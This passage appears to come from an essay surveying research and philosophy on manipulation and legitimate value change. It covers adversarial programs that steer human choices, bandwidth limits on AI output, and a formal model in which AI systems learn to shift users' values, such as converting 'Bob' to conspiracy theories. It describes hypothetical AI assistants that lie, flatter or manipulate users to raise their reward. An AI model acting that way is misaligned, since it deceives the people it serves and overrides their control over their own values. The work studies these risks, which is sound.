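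None of these experiments changed anyone's values. Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility that similar changes could make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy, but they didn't test it.

### Steering people with rewards

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) steered people's choices using little more than the timing of small rewards. In one of their games, 157 people chose repeatedly between a left and a right square. After each choice they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, a program decided which squares would pay. It was designed to make people prefer one side, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so neither was better overall.

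Players chose the program's side 70% of the time. The researchers had used data from 484 earlier players to train a neural network to predict human choices, then trained the program against that network. The program tended to put rewards on the other side when the player was unlikely to look there. No single smiley or sad face would have seemed suspicious, and a player who saw only the results of their own choices could not have discovered the pattern.

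In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) calculate that there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards over 100 choices, or about 155 bits. After each choice, the player sees only whether the chosen option gives a reward, so at most 100 of those bits reach the player.

Another game needed far less. In each of ten rounds, the player received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the program. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the program returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. Ten choices among five options allow about 9.8 million sequences, or 23 bits, which is below the level Christiano thought probably safe. A program trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once people were investing more, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than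 a random strategy.

This shows that people can be exploited with fewer than 27 bits, but it doesn't refute Christiano's guess, which was about turning a careful researcher into a saboteur. These players lost only a few cents. The program also got information from the players, because it saw each investment before deciding on a repayment, and a limit on what a system may say doesn't account for what it learns from replies.

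Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a version of the program to make the final earnings as equal as possible. It narrowed the gap while choosing from the same five repayments, so a bandwidth limit would apply equally to the fair program and the greedy one.

A program can also steer people without an elaborate search. Dan and Loewenstein turned the two-sided game into a competition to design the most effective reward schedule, and the organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report that their algorithm won, drawing 69.8% of choices to the side it favoured. They based it on a simple hunch that people like regularity. Rewards on the favoured side followed an easy pattern, which broke off whenever the player tried the other side. Players who split their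 choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, while the rest collected 24.6.

The competition's organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), drew a different lesson from it. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, they concluded that quantitative models of choice were the most successful way to steer people. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the simple pattern did about as well in its experiment as Dezfouli and colleagues' trained program did in theirs.

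This kind of steering may be easier to detect from people's behaviour than from the rewards themselves. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small neural networks to data from two tasks of this kind and found that adversarial rewards changed people's overall pattern of responses. They could also partly predict who was susceptible before the steering began, and classed 36% of people as resistant. They propose auditing online services by fitting such a network to each user's activity and flagging unusual drift. The audit would examine the effect on the user, regardless of how many bits it took to produce.

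### Bandwidth as a test of legitimacy

A bandwidth limit is attractive because an engineer can count the messages a system can send without knowing anything about the receiver's mind. The limit also holds however clever the system is, which matters if future systems discover new ways of influencing people. If a clinic's assistant could send only one of 10,000 prewritten explanations, staff could read them all before any patient did. Each reply would carry about 13 bits. But eight replies would carry more than 100 bits in total, and nobody could check all the possible sequences.

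Limiting how much a system can say blocks good explanations as readily as bad ones. A doctor who could say only ten words, for example, would struggle to help a patient decide whether to have an operation. Christiano acknowledges a version of this drawback with the example of translating a French sentence when no translator is allowed to see all of it. The translation gets worse, and after the task has been split enough times, the system may contain no knowledge of French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. He hoped that such a system could make up for this by learning to use outside sources of knowledge.

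Bandwidth is also a strange basis for judging a particular influence, because it depends on what the sender *could* have said. If a simple device and an assistant both answer "yes", with the same effect on the listener, the device's answer is one of two possible messages and the assistant's is one of a vast number. Daniel's friend could have said anything in English when he talked about jazz, and that was no reason for Daniel to distrust him.

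Finally, even a strict limit on how much a system can say allows a one-word lie. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to search her late father's letters and tell her whether he ever mentioned her. A false "no" is only one bit, but it could permanently change how much she cares about him. Checking the permitted messages in advance wouldn't prevent this, because "no" is a good answer when it is true.

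## Influence that bypasses a person's reasoning

The simplest version of the process criterion counts influence as illegitimate only when it bypasses a person's reasoning. It therefore wrongly allows that false "no", because the lie works through the woman's reasoning. She hears that her father's letters don't mention her, takes this as evidence of how little he cared, and comes to care less about him. A sensible person might take each of those steps.

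Philosophers have had the same difficulty defining manipulation, and most of the ideas for a better version come from their attempts.

### Bypassing, trickery and pressure

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on manipulation, Robert Noggle sorts most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

The standard example of bypassing is a subliminal message that makes people want a Coke without thinking about it, though subliminal advertising probably has nothing like that power. If bypassing means that people don't think about the choice at all, it also excludes most everyday manipulation, since people who give in to a guilt trip or constant nagging have usually thought about it, often at length.

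Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose instead that manipulation is hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers deception and many psychological tricks, but not a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may know what the smell is for and still want the house more because of it. Klenk also objects that the definition in practice makes victims responsible for staying alert, since it implies that exposing manipulation is enough to end it.

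Trickery accounts identify manipulation by the faulty mental state the manipulator is trying to produce. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago tricks Othello into false beliefs and baseless suspicions. The lie about the letters is also an easy case for this account. Some philosophers judge what is faulty by the manipulator's own standard, and others by an objective one. The choice matters if the man who recruited Elsa to the cult sincerely believed everything he told her, because by his own standard he didn't trick her.

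Some accounts include pressure as well as trickery, because nagging and peer pressure needn't involve any trick. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. Noggle has since tried to unify trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of getting people to make mistakes. In his view, people who give in to pressure make the mistake of choosing against their own better judgement. Pressure matters less for values than for conduct, though. The patient takes the drug but still isn't convinced he needs it. Pressure changes what someone cares about only if they eventually come to agree with what they are going along with, as may happen in a cult.

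Moti Gorin's definition deals better with the lie. He describes manipulation as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and adds that the target's own rationality can work normally throughout. The woman's feelings respond to the assistant's answer, but the answer doesn't reflect what is in the letters, so the process as a whole fails to track her reasons. Massimo Renzo goes further and argues that manipulators use people's capacity to respond to reasons. They need the target to think, and they arrange things so that the thinking goes wrong.

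Noggle objects to such accounts because "reasons" can mean many things, such as what would actually be good for a person, what she has evidence for, or what morality requires. The woman's evidence supported her conclusion, but the facts didn't.

### Douglas's right against mental interference

Most people would say that a stranger who strokes the back of someone's neck on a packed train has wronged that person. In *New Book*, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's post about *Protecting Minds*, Douglas suggests thinking the same way about a game designer who uses loot boxes to increase a player's desire to keep playing.

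Douglas gives two arguments for a right against such interference. The first is that this right best explains why, in some cases, a person seems to wrong someone else by influencing their mind. The second is that people own themselves, and therefore their minds, and that ownership brings a right against interference. The self-ownership argument will mostly persuade readers who already think people own themselves, so the argument from cases probably matters more.

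His right covers influence that is insensitive to reasons only if it *significantly* alters the person's mental states, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026). In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a blog post about one page of the book, he explains that the size of an interference may depend on how important the altered state is. A belief in the scientific method is important because many other beliefs depend on it. An attachment to a friend who died long ago may affect little else but can be important simply because the person regards it as important.

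In the same post, Douglas imagines someone slipping a mood-boosting drug into a gloomy friend's coffee. The gloom lifts, and partly as a result the friend develops a passion for model trains over the next few days. Douglas thinks the seriousness of the interference depends on how important the gloom was, but he isn't sure whether the new passion counts as well. This matters for AI systems because many value changes would be knock-on effects of this sort. A recommender selects only what Finley sees next. If Finley's later love of jazz doesn't count towards the size of the interference, there may have been hardly any.

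Douglas presents mental interference as another category of influence, alongside manipulation, coercion and persuasion. The right he proposes therefore doesn't have to cover the lie about the letters, but a general test of legitimacy does.

### A stricter right and a looser test

*The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024) analyses the right at stake as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons. This right is much wider than Douglas's, protecting people not only from secret drugging and subliminal messages but also from advertisements and nudges that offer no reasons. On this account, trying to change someone's thinking is fully permissible only if the attempt seeks to engage their rational faculties. This still seems to leave a gap, because a competent liar also seeks to engage those faculties.

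Ammann's test is how far people steered a change in their values, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. It doesn't cover how the mind gets from one value to another. Daniel could have given up on jazz after any concert. Someone who rewards herself with chocolate after every run until she loves running has conditioned herself, but she passes easily because the scheme is hers and she can drop it. The woman with the letters is a harder case, because nothing prevents her from reading them herself but she doesn't know she needs to.

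Some worthwhile changes are also hard to stop halfway, and stopping may be less safe than finishing. Ammann takes this objection seriously but keeps the test, accepting that it will sometimes rule out changes that people would have been glad of. Her example is a button that would magically make everyone in the world peaceful. Under her test, nobody may press it unless each person has some way to back out.

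### Emotional appeals and nudges

A graphic picture of what smoking does to the lungs may tell a smoker nothing new and still frighten him into quitting. If reason excludes emotion, the picture bypasses his reason, and asking a bully to imagine being bullied bypasses the bully's. Few people would call either manipulative. Trickery accounts more sensibly hold that frightening someone is acceptable when the fear fits the danger.

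If we consider only the smoker's reaction, a gruesome enough picture awkwardly fails the test of reasons-sensitivity, because it would probably frighten him just as much if cigarettes were harmless. But if they were harmless, the health agency presumably wouldn't have used the picture. The process is therefore sensitive to reasons if it includes the agency's decision as well as the smoker's reaction.

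That helps with the lie too, but the sender's good judgement can't be enough by itself. A conscientious doctor might secretly drug people into giving up smoking, and only when the medical evidence is overwhelming. Her decisions would respond perfectly to the reasons, but her patients' reasoning would play no part in their quitting, and the drug is the kind of intervention that Douglas thinks most obviously infringes the right. The frightened smoker can at least compare his fear with what he knows about cigarettes. So the process criterion seems to require that the sender choose the message in response to the reasons and that the receiver be able to respond to them too.

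Some nudges bypass a person's reasoning and others don't. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon describes it as having a 90% survival rate than if she describes it as having a 10% fatality rate. Both descriptions give the same facts, so a patient whose choice depends on which one he hears isn't responding to the facts. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to use one description or the other, or at least put one first. Noggle replies with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers inevitably bump into each other. If a passenger on his way to a job interview deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, the fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse him.

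Still, the surgeon may have a good reason to mention survival, for example if her patients tend to panic at the word "fatality" and stop listening. *Nudges in a post-truth world* defends some nudges along these lines, arguing that the mechanisms they rely on are part of the capacity to deliberate. A defence like this may also cover brain interventions, such as the drug in Douglas's cafeteria. In any case, the framing of an operation usually affects a single decision and doesn't change the patient's values.

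### True facts chosen to mislead

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that manipulation can rely entirely on the truth. Someone could stop a friend from boarding a plane just by telling her about recent crashes. The crashes were real, and she is right to treat them as evidence of danger, but she ends up far more afraid of flying than she should be.

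The fault lies in what the speaker chose to mention, so we won't find it if we look only at the friend's reasoning. The speaker would have mentioned the crashes however safe the plane was. The philosopher Thomas Mitchell makes a related point about targeted advertising and political campaigns. A campaign can mislead its audience by choosing who sees which arguments, even if it uses only rational persuasion. Each voter gets a sound argument but none of the arguments that a campaign manager judged less likely to work on them.

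Forbidding speakers to select facts wouldn't work, because a doctor can't tell a patient everything and an assistant asked about flying can't list every flight that landed safely. Whether the selection is legitimate depends on whether the speaker chose the facts because they bear on the listener's question or because they would sway the listener. A bystander often can't tell the speaker's reason from the words alone.

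### Loot boxes

Loot boxes are close to the opposite case. The player may know the odds and the company may have said nothing false, but the random prizes still strengthen the desire to keep playing, whether or not the game is worth the time. Douglas writes only that loot boxes "likely" fall within the scope of the right.

His caution is justified, because conditioning and appreciation are hard to separate. Daniel also listened to jazz, sometimes enjoyed it and so kept listening, which a psychologist could describe as reward strengthening a habit. But his enjoyment depended on the music, and a player's enjoyment of a well-made game is also a good reason to keep playing. To show that loot boxes interfere with the player's mind, one would have to show that the desire to play would have grown about as much in a dull game with the same prizes.

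Trickery accounts can fail to cover the problem if the player has no false beliefs or inappropriate emotions, though a trickery theorist could reply that the desire itself is faulty. Under Ammann's test, the answer depends on the player, because someone who can put the game down is still in control and someone who has tried to stop and failed isn't.

### Coming to value something new

Aspiration poses a problem for the process criterion because aspirants can't yet see most of the reasons for the change. Callard answers that they act on *proleptic* reasons, which rest on an indirect and incomplete grasp of some good. Daniel couldn't have said what he was missing in jazz, but his suspicion that he was missing something gave him a reason to keep listening. That suspicion was open to correction, since another year of boredom would have given him grounds to conclude that he was wrong.

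Paul's transformative experiences are harder to judge, because a decision to have a child may look irrational beforehand but rational to the parent afterwards. Ammann reads Paul as accepting such changes as a kind of glitch in human rationality, and Callard as showing that at least one way of acquiring values is rational. A parent's love also isn't obviously sensitive to reasons, since most parents would have loved a different child just as much. Yet hardly anyone thinks parents acquire this love illegitimately. One explanation is that the right against mental interference concerns what other people do to someone's mind, and no one else produced the change.

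The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi asks when it is permissible to try to stop someone from making a transformative choice. He proposes a "right to revelatory autonomy", roughly a right to find out through one's own choices who one will become. In *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald question whether he has established it. If this right exists, a friend or an AI assistant that tricks someone out of having children may wrong them even if their values do not change.

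Finley had no inkling that jazz was worth exploring, and Ammann counts that against the change. But many people have come to love a kind of music because they happened to hear it in a shop, and it would be odd to call those changes illegitimate. So the lack of an inkling can't be the only problem with Finley's case.

### Most ordinary influence is partly non-rational

People dress up for job interviews, although their clothes on one day are poor evidence of what they will be like at work. They flatter their hosts and put nervous guests at ease. Shlomo Cohen counts much of this as manipulation, so he denies that manipulation is even typically bad. Sarah Buss argues that courtship involves much manipulation and that an autonomous person wouldn't rationally reject all of it. If the process criterion makes most of social life illegitimate, that is a reason to reject it.

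Part of the reply is that unconscious processes can be sensitive to reasons. People usually believe what a trustworthy friend tells them without consciously weighing it, but they would drop the belief if the friend turned out to be a habitual liar. The belief therefore responds to a relevant reason without deliberation. Klenk uses this example to show that bypassing deliberation isn't the same as manipulating.

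Douglas's requirement that the alteration be significant excludes many of the remaining cases, such as the interview suit. But like a limit on the size of each message, it misses changes that build up gradually, since each recommendation may fall below the threshold even if Finley's tastes change greatly over a year. A threshold for the total change would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which of the year's influences to add together.

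A further reply is that illegitimate influence may sometimes be justified. Noggle imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into staying away. Most people would think the friend did the right thing, but also that it would have been better to find another way. The manipulation is a reason against what the friend did, but not a decisive one. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* also leaves some room for this view, since it describes reason-giving as the only *fully* permissible method.

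### Whether minds need a right of their own

Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel argue against any right to mental integrity. They argue that such a right would demand too much, because people have no general duty to refrain from influencing or interpreting each other's minds. They also argue that it is superfluous, because more familiar rights already explain the wrongs in question. Sophie Gibert similarly holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right.

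A familiar right can explain what is wrong with putting a drug in someone's coffee, since this violates their right to control what enters their body. A subliminal image is harder to explain this way, because it does nothing to the body that an ordinary image doesn't, and it needn't contain a lie. If it wrongs the viewer, the critics have to find a familiar right that it infringes, one that people had reason to believe in before this case came up. In his argument from cases, Douglas tries to show that they can't always do so. Douglas and Forsberg describe another argument, that anyone who accepts a legal right to bodily integrity must, to be consistent, also accept a legal right to mental integrity.

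Aas, in *In defence of mental integrity*, replies to both objections by comparing the mind with other things that have integrity, such as bodies, territories and data. In each case the right protects a boundary so that the system inside it can hold together. Aas distinguishes the mental boundary from the boundaries of the body and the self, and denies that every crossing without consent is a trespass. If Aas is correct, a remark that changes someone's mind can cross the boundary without wronging them, and the right to mental integrity isn't too demanding.

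But this works only once someone specifies which crossings are wrongful. Aas admits that the right faces many difficulties and concludes only that we may well need it. The process criterion doesn't depend on how this debate is resolved, so someone who agrees with Gibert that all the wrongs are violations of other rights can still use reasons-sensitivity to tell which influences deserve suspicion.

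### When the influence produces the endorsement

Asking people whether they accept the change doesn't avoid these disputes, because Elsa's cult would pass that test. Focquaert and Schermer follow the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who held that the process by which people come to identify with their values must be free of influences like brainwashing.

Justin Caouette, who commented on their article, isn't convinced. He imagines Manuel, who never acts morally and is proud of it. One night his mother secretly makes him more empathetic while he sleeps. Manuel wakes up, is surprised to find that he cares about other people, and can still tell a coherent story about his life. Caouette doesn't see what Manuel has lost. He says people often change without knowing why, as when they wake up edgy, or when they mature over the years, without having deliberated about it.

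Focquaert and Schermer accept this for passing moods, which people can step back from and decide how to handle. They worry about changes so radical that the person stepping back is no longer quite the same person. But no one's standpoint is free of outside influence. Daniel judges music with tastes that his parents and schoolfriends helped to form, and a rule that discounted every endorsement shaped by others would discount all endorsements.

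A better question is whether the person can still revise their endorsement in response to reasons. If Manuel learns what his mother did, thinks it over and decides that he is better this way, his endorsement has some weight, although what she did was still wrong. Elsa's has less, because a cult teaches its members to dismiss the considerations that might change their minds.

Klenk gives a version of this problem in which an AI system influences its users' views about manipulation until they regard covert influence, and attempts to make them err, as legitimate persuasion. If surveyed, they would report no complaints. Klenk thinks designers shouldn't simply adopt the users' new standard, though he leaves open how much weight to give it. The example is also a problem for Ammann's test, because the power to stop a change is worth little to people who no longer want to use it.

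### Systems that don't intend anything

Many definitions of manipulation require an intention, such as the intention to lead someone astray. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and page layouts and keeps whichever ones make people stay longest. It may well settle on designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them deliberately.

Even between people, manipulation may not require a deliberate intention to mislead. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that someone aims to get their way and is reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives who neglect her. Joan is trying to make them feel guilty, but she doesn't consciously intend to.

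Carroll and colleagues break the problem down for AI systems into incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

- *Incentives.* A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward it receives in training. One can draw a diagram of what affects what, and look for a path that runs from the system's actions, through the user's state of mind, to the reward. A recommender has such a path if predictable users are easier to keep watching. An incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation can also occur without one, since an untrained system could in principle hit on manipulative behaviour by luck.
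- *Intent.* Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One way to test for this is to change how its actions affect the world and see whether it adapts. If an assistant's flattery stopped working and it switched to guilt, that would suggest more than an accident.
- *Covertness.* This is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, separate hidden aims from hidden means. A viewer may know perfectly well that a site wants to keep her watching, and not know that it does so by occasionally suggesting videos ever more sympathetic to a conspiracy theory.
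- *Harm.* Without some notion of harm, a program that orders maths exercises so as to change what pupils believe about maths might count as manipulative, but people disagree about which changes in belief or preference are harmful.

Of these, covertness is the closest to a process criterion, and Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. Klenk's house buyers don't fit either description very well. They know what the cookies are for and never agreed to the smell, but nobody is forcing them to buy. Covertness is also difficult to measure. Users and designers may both be wrong about how a system works, and asking people whether it changed them can prompt them to say yes.

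Intent seems less necessary. Whether a change in someone's values was sensitive to reasons doesn't depend on what the sender was thinking, or on whether the sender could think. Carroll and colleagues are reluctant to drop intent entirely, because a system that tries actions at random will sometimes do something covert and harmful that it never repeats, and "manipulation" seems too strong a word for that. Even if it is, the user has still been influenced. Intent matters more for deciding whom to blame, and they are clear that the designers remain responsible however the system is described.

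Klenk's account of manipulation doesn't require intent. He holds that influence is manipulative when it aims at some effect but the method wasn't chosen to reveal reasons to the person. Manipulators needn't want to deceive anyone, but they use whatever works and are indifferent to whether people see good reasons. An "aim" can be a function as well as a thought, so the account also applies to software. Klenk mentions web designers who let a program test several versions of a page and automatically adopt the winner. If the winner makes it exhausting to cancel a subscription, the designers have manipulated their customers through indifference, even if they never looked at the page.

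This describes the sender's side of the process well. It covers the friend who lists plane crashes and an assistant that says "no" regardless of what is in the letters. Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what the system said to a user with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons, but nobody can reliably work out what it would have said. He also admits that his account risks classifying all generative AI as manipulative, because such systems produce plausible text whether or not it reveals reasons. The criterion would then no longer separate good uses from bad ones.

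A receiver can also respond to reasons when the sender is indifferent to them. Suppose the recommender offered Finley jazz only because jazz clips held Finley's attention, and would have offered anything else that worked as well. The recommender would then be indifferent in Klenk's sense. Finley's response might still have been sensitive to reasons, if Finley would have tired of the music had it offered nothing of value. Or the clips may have been so well made that they could have led Finley to like anything, and the viewing history would look much the same in either case.

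## Judging influence by its results

Anyone can apply the outcome criterion by asking Finley whether life is better with jazz in it, without working out how the clips affected Finley's reasoning. The main possible standards for a good result are the person's welfare, their approval before the change, their approval after it, and the approval of an idealised version of them.

### Four standards for a good result

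If welfare is the standard, influence is illegitimate when it leaves a person worse off. By this standard, the influence of Elsa's cult can be illegitimate even while she praises the cult. Franklin and colleagues quote a draft of the EU's AI law that applied a similar test, banning AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause physical or psychological harm.

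But people can be wronged without being harmed, as when someone slips a mood-boosting drug into a gloomy friend's coffee. The welfare standard also needs an account of what makes a life go well. If a good life means getting what one wants, we have to decide whether to count what people wanted before the influence or what they want afterward.

Approval given before the change has the advantage that the influence can't have produced it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. When she later asks it to order fast food, it can refuse because she authorized it to beforehand. The drawback is that people are often poor judges of things they don't yet care about, as Daniel was of jazz.

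Someone who has been through a change knows what it is like, so there is good reason to ask for their approval afterwards. But an AI system can manufacture this approval, much as Elsa's cult did. Suppose Alice's assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly, feels no guilt and is truly satisfied, although she would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the original instruction.

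The remaining standard is what Alice would approve of if she were well informed, calm and had plenty of time to think. The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed judging ethical questions from the standpoint of such an ideal observer. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should aim at what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. Under such ideal conditions, Elsa would presumably reject the cult, but Daniel could still welcome jazz.

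Nobody can consult these people. Firth thought his observer would have to be omniscient. Nor can anyone infer their views from how real people behave without further assumptions. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone can't reveal both what people want and how rational they are. For example, a beginner who keeps losing at chess behaves much like someone who is trying to lose.

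Franklin and colleagues also point out that people have preferences about the conditions of idealisation. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they might not accept that a calm and detached version of themselves speaks for them. An influence could also change their minds about which version does.

### A model in which the judge can change

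Alice's answer can depend on whether we ask her before or after the influence, because the influence can change the standard she judges by. Micah Carroll, Stuart Russell and three co-authors modeled this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that learns from rewards. It has four parts:

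- a set *S* of states that the world can be in;
- a set *A* of actions that the system can take;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores each such step.

The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes expected total reward over its planning horizon of *H* steps.

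In this standard model, *R* never changes. The team's dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set Θ of states of mind, each with its own reward function R_θ. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world. A state of mind includes anything that affects how the person scores events, such as beliefs and emotions, so θ can change without the person's values changing.

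The same step can now get a different score from each state of mind, and the model doesn't determine which score to use. The designer has to decide whose judgement counts by choosing a function U(ξ), which scores a whole history ξ of states, states of mind and actions.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the team's main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it doesn't, he keeps his original values or returns to them. His scores for each action depend on his values:

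| | Show him nothing | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original values | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's values as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The original Bob wants never to see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob wants to keep seeing it even if he loses his new beliefs.

Suppose we score each step by the values Bob has at that step, which seems fair because he is the one living through it. The first exposure scores −100 and each of the other *H* − 1 exposures scores +100, so always exposing him scores 100(*H* − 2), while never exposing him scores 10*H*. Never exposing him scores higher over two steps, 20 to 0, but always exposing him scores higher over three, 100 to 30, and over any longer period, because its lead grows by 90 with each further step. By his original values, always exposing him would score −100*H*.

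Bob's gain of 100 points a step shows that converting him is good for him only if a point from the original Bob is worth the same as a point from the converted Bob. If the original Bob knew how the system added up the scores, he could rate the first exposure at −100,000 to protect himself. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and so on without end.

Another of the team's examples shows that scoring each step by a person's current values can favour influence that the person never wants. Suppose a woman's original values give 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while her influenced values give 25 and 20. With either set of values, she would rather be left alone. Over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50 points. Influencing her nine times and then leaving her alone earns 185, because her influenced values give both options higher scores.

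### How far ahead the system plans

A short planning horizon sometimes prevents this kind of influence. Converting Bob, for example, brings no net gain within one or two steps. A system that plans two steps ahead can't learn to carry out a manipulation that takes five. Even when it could carry one out, it may not plan far enough ahead to reach a net gain.

The team also proved a more general result for simple worlds with two sets of values, where the outcome of each action is certain and a person whose values change can't return to the original ones. Suppose the system can earn a higher long-run average score per step after the change than it ever could without it. Then scoring each step by the values the person holds at that step makes it optimal to cause the change, provided the horizon is long enough. Any loss in score from making the change is temporary, while the gain continues until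 the end of the horizon.

However, a short horizon can also hide the harms of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that optimises only for the next step will favour it.

Influencing a person can even score higher than leaving them alone over medium horizons but not over short or long ones. In an example from the paper's appendix, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the points per step eventually falling below zero. Influence has the higher total for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. Cutting the horizon from 20 steps to 10 would therefore create an incentive to influence people, and cutting it further to 5 would remove that incentive.

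### Freezing the values people start with

If we score every step by the values Bob had at the start, converting him scores −100*H* and leaving him alone scores 10*H*, so the system leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his values, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then returned to the values he held before he was a conspiracy theorist and asked it to stop, it would convert him again, because only the values it first learned count.

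The team calls this *reward lock-in*. They also describe Charlie, who talks to a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. Retraining the chatbot from time to time may not help, because it may already have kept Charlie's preferences from changing, and it would then be trained on the same ones again.

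*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises two common practices for assuming that values don't change. Some developers align AI to a fixed set of values, while others build personalised assistants that aim to satisfy the user's inferred current preferences. A personalised assistant can adapt when the user changes for other reasons, but it isn't designed to help them discover something new.

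Ammann argues that obstructing legitimate value change is a harm in its own right, because it takes away people's freedom to shape who they become. She compares it to a society systematically preventing its members from pursuing their aspirations. The obstruction can be gentle, as when a music service never plays Daniel any jazz. Ammann thinks that turning values into explicit measures makes this worse, because people stop noticing whatever the measures leave out. Schools that concentrate on grades, for example, may overlook curiosity.

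Scoring by initial values doesn't even guarantee that those values survive. The team adapted an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. If his AI assistant pushes him into writing poetry, he will come to hate the life of a poet. Judged by his initial values, the assistant should still push him into it and keep him there, although every step scores −10 by the values he then has.

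### Eight ways of choosing the judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight objectives, which differ in whose values they use for scoring. The table shows what a system would do under each objective if Bob starts with his original values, Derek starts with his ambition, and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose values score each step | Bob | Derek |
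|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
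| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system may not alter how their values develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | A single set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

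The final-reward objective corresponds to approval after the change and gives a system the most freedom to manipulate. It favours converting Bob even with only one step, because the converted Bob judges his own conversion. More oddly, it leads the system to keep Derek writing poetry until the last step and then leave him alone, apparently because his ambition returns and he looks back with approval on all the poetry he hated writing.

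The objective based on natural shifts lets people's values develop only as they would have without the system. That would be a poor standard for a tutor or a therapist, whose job is partly to help people change in ways they wouldn't manage alone. It also requires designers to work out what would have happened without the system, and on a social network it isn't obvious what it would mean for the system to do nothing.

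A designer who uses the privileged-reward objective could choose an idealised person's values if those were known. But even the right values wouldn't prevent the problem with Derek, because satisfying one set of values can require giving someone a different set.

The system leaves both men alone only under the constrained objective and ParetoUD. The constrained objective forbids the system to alter how anyone's values develop. A looser rule would cap the size of the change.

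ParetoUD allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. The "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which means a policy has to score at least as well as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy can beat by one set of values without scoring worse by another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

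Few real choices suit everyone Bob might become, and ParetoUD gives each of those people a veto, including the ones he would hate to become. Suppose he asks the system for an article debunking a conspiracy theory. If he could become a conspiracy theorist who would rather it did nothing, the system has to refuse, even if he never becomes that person.

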